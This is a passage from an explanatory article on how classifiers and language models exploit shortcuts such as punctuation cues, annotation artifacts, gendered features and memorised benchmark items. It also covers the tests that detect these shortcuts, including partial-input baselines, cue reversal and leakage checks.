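where s is the model's score for blocking the image and m is a margin. The loss is zero only if the strict policy raises the score by at least m, which is impossible for a model that ignores the policy. The trained model still found unfamiliar policies harder. Its accuracy was 86.3 per cent on policies from the families it had trained on, and 69.9 on new ones.

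*SingGuard* (2026) also relabels the same content under edited policies, but includes edits that leave the right answer unchanged, because otherwise a model could learn that any edit reverses the label. *SafePyramid* (2026) requires the model to name every rule that a conversation violates, which makes it harder to be right by luck. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains on one policy and tests on others with different categories of harm, since a model might handle small edits and still fail when the whole policy is new.

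### When one rule is enough

If the terminal company only ever asks whether messages are urgent, sticking does no harm. The company could delete the instruction from the training and test prompts and save the cost of processing it. Moderation services have long worked this way. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. Such classifiers are fast and cheap, and OpenAI has found that those trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

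Overflow can be tolerable in a first filter. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out content that might matter, and a slower model that reads the policy then reviews that content. A first classifier that flags too much gives the second model more to review, but causes no wrong decisions if the second model is reliable. If the first classifier blocked messages on its own, overflow would affect users who had broken no rule.

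A classifier that ignores its prompt is most dangerous when people believe that editing the prompt has worked. Suppose the company decides that a message is urgent only if the shop is open, and adds this to the prompt. The new definition changes the right answer for 60 of the 1,000 test messages. If the classifier was right about 55 of those 60 under the old definition and ignores the edit, it is now right about only 5. Its overall accuracy falls from 90 to 85 per cent, which the company might mistake for the normal effect of a more complicated rule. The company would find the fault by checking those 60 messages separately, and could then relabel the affected training messages and train again.

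## Shortcuts that remain when the prompt is clean

A classifier that scores 90 per cent without examples or notes in its prompt may still rely on a shortcut in the message itself. Suppose 90 per cent of the terminal company's urgent messages contain an exclamation mark and only 10 per cent of the others do. A classifier that answers 1 only when it finds an exclamation mark gets 90 per cent of new messages right without having learned anything about card payments.

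The company fills in its removal grid for two copies of the model that both learned this rule. It then repeats the grid on reversed messages, where 90 per cent of the messages that are *not* urgent contain an exclamation mark and only 10 per cent of the urgent ones do. The labels still follow the company's definition. (The untrained scores are invented and assume that the untrained model ignores punctuation.)

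| | Ordinary messages, examples | Ordinary messages, no examples | Reversed messages, examples | Reversed messages, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78 | 70 | 78 | 70 |
| Trained with examples | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Trained without examples | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

On ordinary messages, every cell looks healthy. Training adds 20 points when the prompt has no examples, and removing the examples lowers neither copy's score. Placebo prompts would also leave the score at 90, and shuffling the training labels would lower it to 50, both of which are healthy results.

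The ordinary test set contains evidence of the problem, but the overall score doesn't show it. Of the 500 urgent messages, 50 have no exclamation mark, and 50 of the other 500 messages have one. The classifier gets all 100 wrong. It therefore misses every urgent message without an exclamation mark, such as Ada's polite report of a dead terminal.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation* gives a formula for how far such a cue shifts a well-trained classifier. Among messages with the same label, it assumes that the cue is unrelated to the rest of the content. Then the formula is

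log-odds(urgent | message) = log-odds(urgent | content) + log [P(cue | urgent) / P(cue | not urgent)]

An exclamation mark adds log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to the log-odds that a message is urgent, and its absence subtracts 2.20. Suppose the words of Ada's message alone give a probability of 0.80, which is a log-odds of 1.39. Without an exclamation mark, the total is −0.81 and the probability falls to 0.31, so the classifier outputs 0. For messages like those in the archive, this is the best prediction a model can make if it can infer no more than that from the words, so more labels with the same pattern will not stop it from using the mark. Inferring more from the words would help, because the same 2.20 matters less when the words alone give a probability near 0 or 1.

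### Rules that agree on the training data

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer predicted the shape.

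At least three rules fit the original pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data favours shape. People consider shape the right rule because of what they mean by "star", which the network had no access to.

Test pictures with the same arrangement cannot show which of these rules the classifier learned. A random split of the company's archive has a milder form of the same weakness, because some messages don't fit the cue. If every urgent message had an exclamation mark and no other message did, there would be no messages to examine where the cue and the label conflict.

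An item's source can also be a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to help make its predictions. A classifier that memorises which shops tend to have emergencies makes the same mistake.

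### Hiding part of the item

A partial-input test trains a model on a part of each item that should not be enough to answer the question. If the model does well anyway, the dataset contains a shortcut. The best-known early tests used natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must be true, might be true or must be false.

To create the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the captions. It got 67.0 per cent right, compared with 34.3 per cent for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it got about 53 per cent, against a baseline of 35 per cent.

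The workers' habits explain much of this. They often wrote false hypotheses by adding "nobody" or "never", or by mentioning a cat, probably because many photos showed dogs. The example in their instructions described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of a true hypothesis. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) found that models without the premise did significantly better than always guessing the most common answer on six of ten such datasets.

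Deleting the easy items does not reliably solve the problem. If researchers removed every false hypothesis containing "no", the word would become a new cue for the other two classes. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing cues across the labels instead.

The terminal company could run this test by replacing every word in its messages with a placeholder, keeping the punctuation, and training a fresh model on the result. If that model scores 90 per cent, punctuation alone predicts most of the labels.

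It would not follow that the company's actual classifier uses punctuation. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model trained on full items ignores the context. They took 600 items that a simple model or a model without the context had labelled correctly, and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed, leaving the other sentence alone. A model that ignored the context would get all of these wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the full items, got about three quarters right.

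Srikanth and Rudinger describe the model's accuracy as consistently above 70 per cent, but it was 42 per cent when the answer changed from "might be true" to "must be true". The model had scored 91 per cent on the original SNLI test set. Some of the rewritten items may be harder, but the misleading cues probably contributed too, even though the model used the context.

A low score on a partial-input test can also mislead. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The two words together determined the label, but neither gave any information about it alone. Using the code words, a model given only one sentence would score at chance, while a model given both could label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

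Something similar could happen in the company's archive. Suppose cafés use exclamation marks in all their urgent messages and no others, while bakeries use them in all their non-urgent messages and no others. If the four combinations of shop type and urgency are equally common, neither punctuation nor shop type predicts the label alone, but together they always do.

Feng and colleagues also found a cue of this sort in the real SNLI data. A model given only the hypothesis scored 70.10 per cent, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6 per cent, solving about 15 per cent of the items that the hypothesis alone could not. For instance, the model correctly classified "The young boy is crying" as false when the noun was "camera", since children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras. The noun could count as weak evidence rather than a shortcut, but using it this way is not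 the reasoning that the dataset was meant to test.

### Removing the nouns

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed classes of words instead of whole sentences. Without its nouns, "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a", and people find many such items difficult or impossible to label. The researchers tested eight large language models and smaller models, such as RoBERTa, that they or others had fine-tuned for the task. They compared MultiNLI (MNLI) with ANLI, for which annotators deliberately wrote hypotheses that fooled strong models.

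They measured how much of its above-chance performance a model keeps:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (score with nouns − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33.3 per cent. OLMo 3 32B scored 90.8 on MNLI with nouns and 73.3 without them, so it kept 40.0 of its 57.5 points above chance, or 70 per cent. The results for all the main models were:

| | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
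| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |

The systems that answered directly kept 36 to 72 per cent on MNLI but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI. Grok 4.7, the one model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on the two tasks. Its figures come from only 400 items per task, so they are weak evidence that reasoning models in general behave differently.

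Some of these figures depend on a correction for answer bias. When the nouns were removed, several models began to give the same answer to almost every item. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer for 87 per cent of MNLI items, up from 52 per cent with intact text. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score over all items from its score on each item, then chose the answer with the highest result. This removes a constant preference without using the correct labels. Without the correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have kept 22 per cent of its performance instead of 49 per cent. The researchers could not apply the correction to Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, which returned no answer scores.

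Fine-tuning also works surprisingly well on text without nouns. After training on such text, RoBERTa scored 85.8 per cent on intact MNLI text, against 87.8 after ordinary training. Solved examples in a prompt showed no comparable effect. Five examples without nouns helped the OLMo models no more consistently than five intact ones, and on MNLI the 32-billion-parameter model kept 72 per cent of its performance with either kind of example.

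### Shortcuts or memory

MNLI is old and widely available, so the models might have kept their scores by recognising items from pre-training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this by checking whether a model could guess a masked word, how much probability it gave an item's rarest tokens, and whether the text appeared in the public training data of the OLMo family. None of these measures was related to how well performance held up. The OLMo data contained premises from about 72 per cent of the items in ANLI's first two rounds but only 21 per cent of MNLI items, the opposite of what we would expect if memorisation explained the scores.

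They also made 80 comparisons between items whose premises appeared in that data and items whose premises did not. Seven showed a significant difference at the 95 per cent level, some in each direction, and about four would be expected to do so by chance.

Their strongest evidence comes from 368 new items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 with instructions to avoid MNLI's known cues. The remaining 52 items paired old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences. Volunteers checked the labels.

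When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75 per cent) than on the cue-free ones (37 to 57 per cent). When they kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", all seven models they tested kept more of their performance on the cue-free items. The models could not have memorized new items, so memory cannot explain either result on those items.

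The cue-free hypotheses were longer, so the two sets differ in more than their cues. Most items also had only one human label, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the gap without nouns was only 4 points. But the reversal is hard to attribute to length alone, and the case for shortcuts is strong. The evidence does not rule out that the models with secret training data memorised the original MNLI items.

The models also scored between 93 and 98 per cent on intact cue-free items, so shortcuts in a benchmark do not show that a model lacks the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

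A model can also stay accurate after part of its input is deleted by using knowledge of the subject. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages, five models kept 64 to 89 per cent of their above-chance performance without the passages. A classifier that used only the words of the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models probably relied on knowledge of biology.

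### Accuracy that stays the same

A shortcut can grow during fine-tuning without any change in accuracy. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose the description that matched a short video of an action. They first asked the original model each question three times without the video and deleted the questions it got right every time. They then fine-tuned it on 57,000 of the remaining questions and tested it on new ones, with and without the video. They also used Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and a different style of question:

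| | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Training task, before | 49.1 | 19.3 |
| Training task, after | 89.6 | 49.8 |
| Perception Test, before | 61.1 | 21.3 |
| Perception Test, after | 61.1 | 38.3 |

On the training task, the model seems to have learned both to use the video and to guess from the wording. On Perception Test, its accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1%, while its accuracy without the video rose by 17 points. Someone who looked only at the accuracy with the video would conclude that fine-tuning had made no difference.

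The 17-point gain needs some caution because the filter had left mostly questions that the original model guessed wrong, so almost any change to its guesses would have raised its score of 21.3 per cent. Perception Test questions have three options, so random guessing would score 33 per cent, only about 5 points below the final 38.3. However, the fine-tuned model was fairly confident in its text-only answers, which suggests more than random guessing, and its score of 49.8 per cent on the training task was far above chance.

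The filter did not prevent the shortcut, because it removed only questions that the original model could already answer from the text. The fine-tuned models learned patterns that the original model had not used. The rise appeared within the first pass through the data, with as few as 1,000 questions, and in all seven models tested. Shuffling the options barely affected it.

Shin and colleagues then blocked weight changes along directions that were active when the model processed text without video. Text-only accuracy on Perception Test rose by only 4.9 points, and accuracy with the video rose from 61.1 to 64.3. The shortcut was therefore unnecessary and probably lowered accuracy with the video.

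### Reversing a cue on purpose

Researchers can test reliance on a cue most directly by controlling how often it appears. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation* did this with two tasks and six models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In the first task, the models classified solutions to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. In training, 95 per cent of the wrong solutions and 5 per cent of the correct ones ended with "I think this solution is incorrect". In the second task, the models classified biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals, and 95 per cent of the attorneys and 5 per cent of the paralegals were men.

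A company could delete the opinion from the prompt because it is a kind of note, but a person's gender is part of the biography itself, just as an exclamation mark is part of a message.

The fine-tuned models below had completion-only training. The test sets kept the training pattern ("matched"), removed it ("balanced") or turned it round ("reversed"). The figures are AUCs averaged over the six models, and a value below 0.5 means that a model tends to rank the items the wrong way:

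| | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before fine-tuning | 0.948 | 0.549 | 0.113 |
| Maths, trained with the cue | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.077 |
| Maths, trained on balanced data | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, before fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.762 |
| Occupation, trained with the cue | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
| Occupation, trained on balanced data | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.945 |

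In both tasks, the models trained with the cue scored highest on the matched test set and lowest on the reversed one. A developer who chose a model by its score on ordinary test items would choose the wrong one. The models trained on balanced data did about equally well on all three test sets, so models could learn the task from the labels once the cue stopped predicting them.

The rows for the original models show that they already followed the stated opinion on mathematics, and fine-tuning made this only slightly worse. On occupations, the original models used gender very little, and fine-tuning created most of the problem. The company therefore needs its model's score on reversed messages from before fine-tuning before it can blame its labels for a shortcut.

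The balanced test would have missed much of the harm on occupations. The fine-tuned models scored 0.793 on that test, almost the same as the 0.789 before training, which looks like a failure to learn rather than a new dependence on gender. Weaker cues did less damage. At 75 per cent instead of 95, the AUC on the corresponding reversed set was 0.837 for occupations and 0.585 for mathematics.

For a cue as simple as an exclamation mark, the company can also edit its test messages. It scores each message once with exclamation marks and once with full stops, and counts how often the answer changes. The label stays the same because punctuation doesn't affect whether a customer can take payments. Averaging the two scores gives a classifier that hardly depends on the mark. Averaging over edited versions raised the reversed AUC from 0.378 to 0.945 on occupations, and from 0.077 to 0.676 on mathematics.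 This method needs no retraining, but someone has to know what the cue is.

A reversed test set is deliberately extreme. The classifier's score of 10 per cent on it shows that the classifier relies on exclamation marks. If future customers use them as past ones did, it will still be right 90 per cent of the time. In practice, the danger is that this pattern may change, for instance if a new contact form strips out punctuation. The mistakes also fall mainly on customers who are in trouble but write politely.

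### True answers that sound alike

A shortcut can also make a test of truthfulness measure style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined a version of TruthfulQA with 790 questions about common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. They trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length, number of negations and amount of hedging. The classifier was not given the questions and contained no knowledge about the world, but it distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9 per cent of the time.

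Most of that came from negation. True answers to questions about misconceptions often contain a negation, so the cue partly follows from the topic. Length mattered more in HaluEval QA, another of the 14 benchmarks checked, where the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. The same six features gave an AUC of 0.973 there and one close to chance on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge.

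Namjoo and colleagues then removed the TruthfulQA pairs that most strengthened these cues, which left 476. To find out whether this changed what a classifier learned, they had a language model write 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answers contained the negations and hedges. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of nine models:

| Internal states from | All 790 pairs | Random 476 pairs | Cleaned 476 pairs |
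|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 24.2 | 45.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 45.6 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

Cleaning gave a statistically significant improvement for five of the nine models. The random subsets of the same size did not help these models, so the gain did not come from having fewer pairs. But the new pairs reversed the same six features that the cleaning had targeted, so the result does not show that the cleaned data are free of other cues. The classifier based on Llama still scored below chance after cleaning, which suggests that some remain. Namjoo and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues' warning about partial inputs that look clean.

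### Answers the model has already seen

A model can also answer test items correctly because they were in its training data. Deleting text from the prompt doesn't prevent this, because the answers are in the weights.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked for such memorisation in four models that had received only pre-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models produced other questions from the same test set, with their correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the whole question, its options or context, and the reference answer all matched.

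ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85 per cent of the science questions in OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first of the four models to last.

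That correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. But the test also misses items that a model has memorised but doesn't happen to write out, or has memorised in different words. The true effect of memorisation on ERNIE's score could therefore be smaller or larger than the 16.6 points.

Another way to detect memorisation is to change the items slightly. The same researchers tested later models on 89 programming tasks, then on versions with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. Memorisation could explain these drops, but so could training on many similar tasks, and the altered tasks may be somewhat harder.

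The terminal company's messages are private, so they were probably not in the pre-training data. Overlap between the training and test messages in its own archive is the greater risk. If 200 of the 1,000 test messages are copies of training messages and the classifier gets all of those right, a score of 90 per cent means it got 700 of the other 800 right, or 87.5 per cent. The company should remove duplicates before splitting the archive into training and test sets, and keep each email thread within one set.

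### Matching the test to the shortcut

The tests find different things, and the company has to choose them according to what its classifier might be using:

| Possible shortcut | Test that can detect it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A known cue, such as an exclamation mark | Reverse the cue, or edit it and count changed answers | Any cue that nobody edits |
| An unknown cue in one part of the message | Train a new model on that part alone | Cues that need two parts together |
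| A combination, such as punctuation and type of shop | Train on the combination without the other words | Combinations that nobody tries |
| The sender's identity | Test on shops that were absent from training | Cues that all shops share |
| Memorised messages | Search for copies and test on newly written messages | Close paraphrases, if the new messages resemble old ones |

A partial-input test shows that a cue is available in the data. To find out whether the finished classifier uses that cue, the company has to change it in the classifier's test messages.

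The company can look for cues it has not thought of by reading the classifier's most confident mistakes, or by asking staff to write urgent messages that sound calm and trivial ones that sound desperate. Neither method is guaranteed to find every cue. Feng and colleagues point out that anyone who could write down every necessary test would already have rules for solving the task and would not need to train a model.
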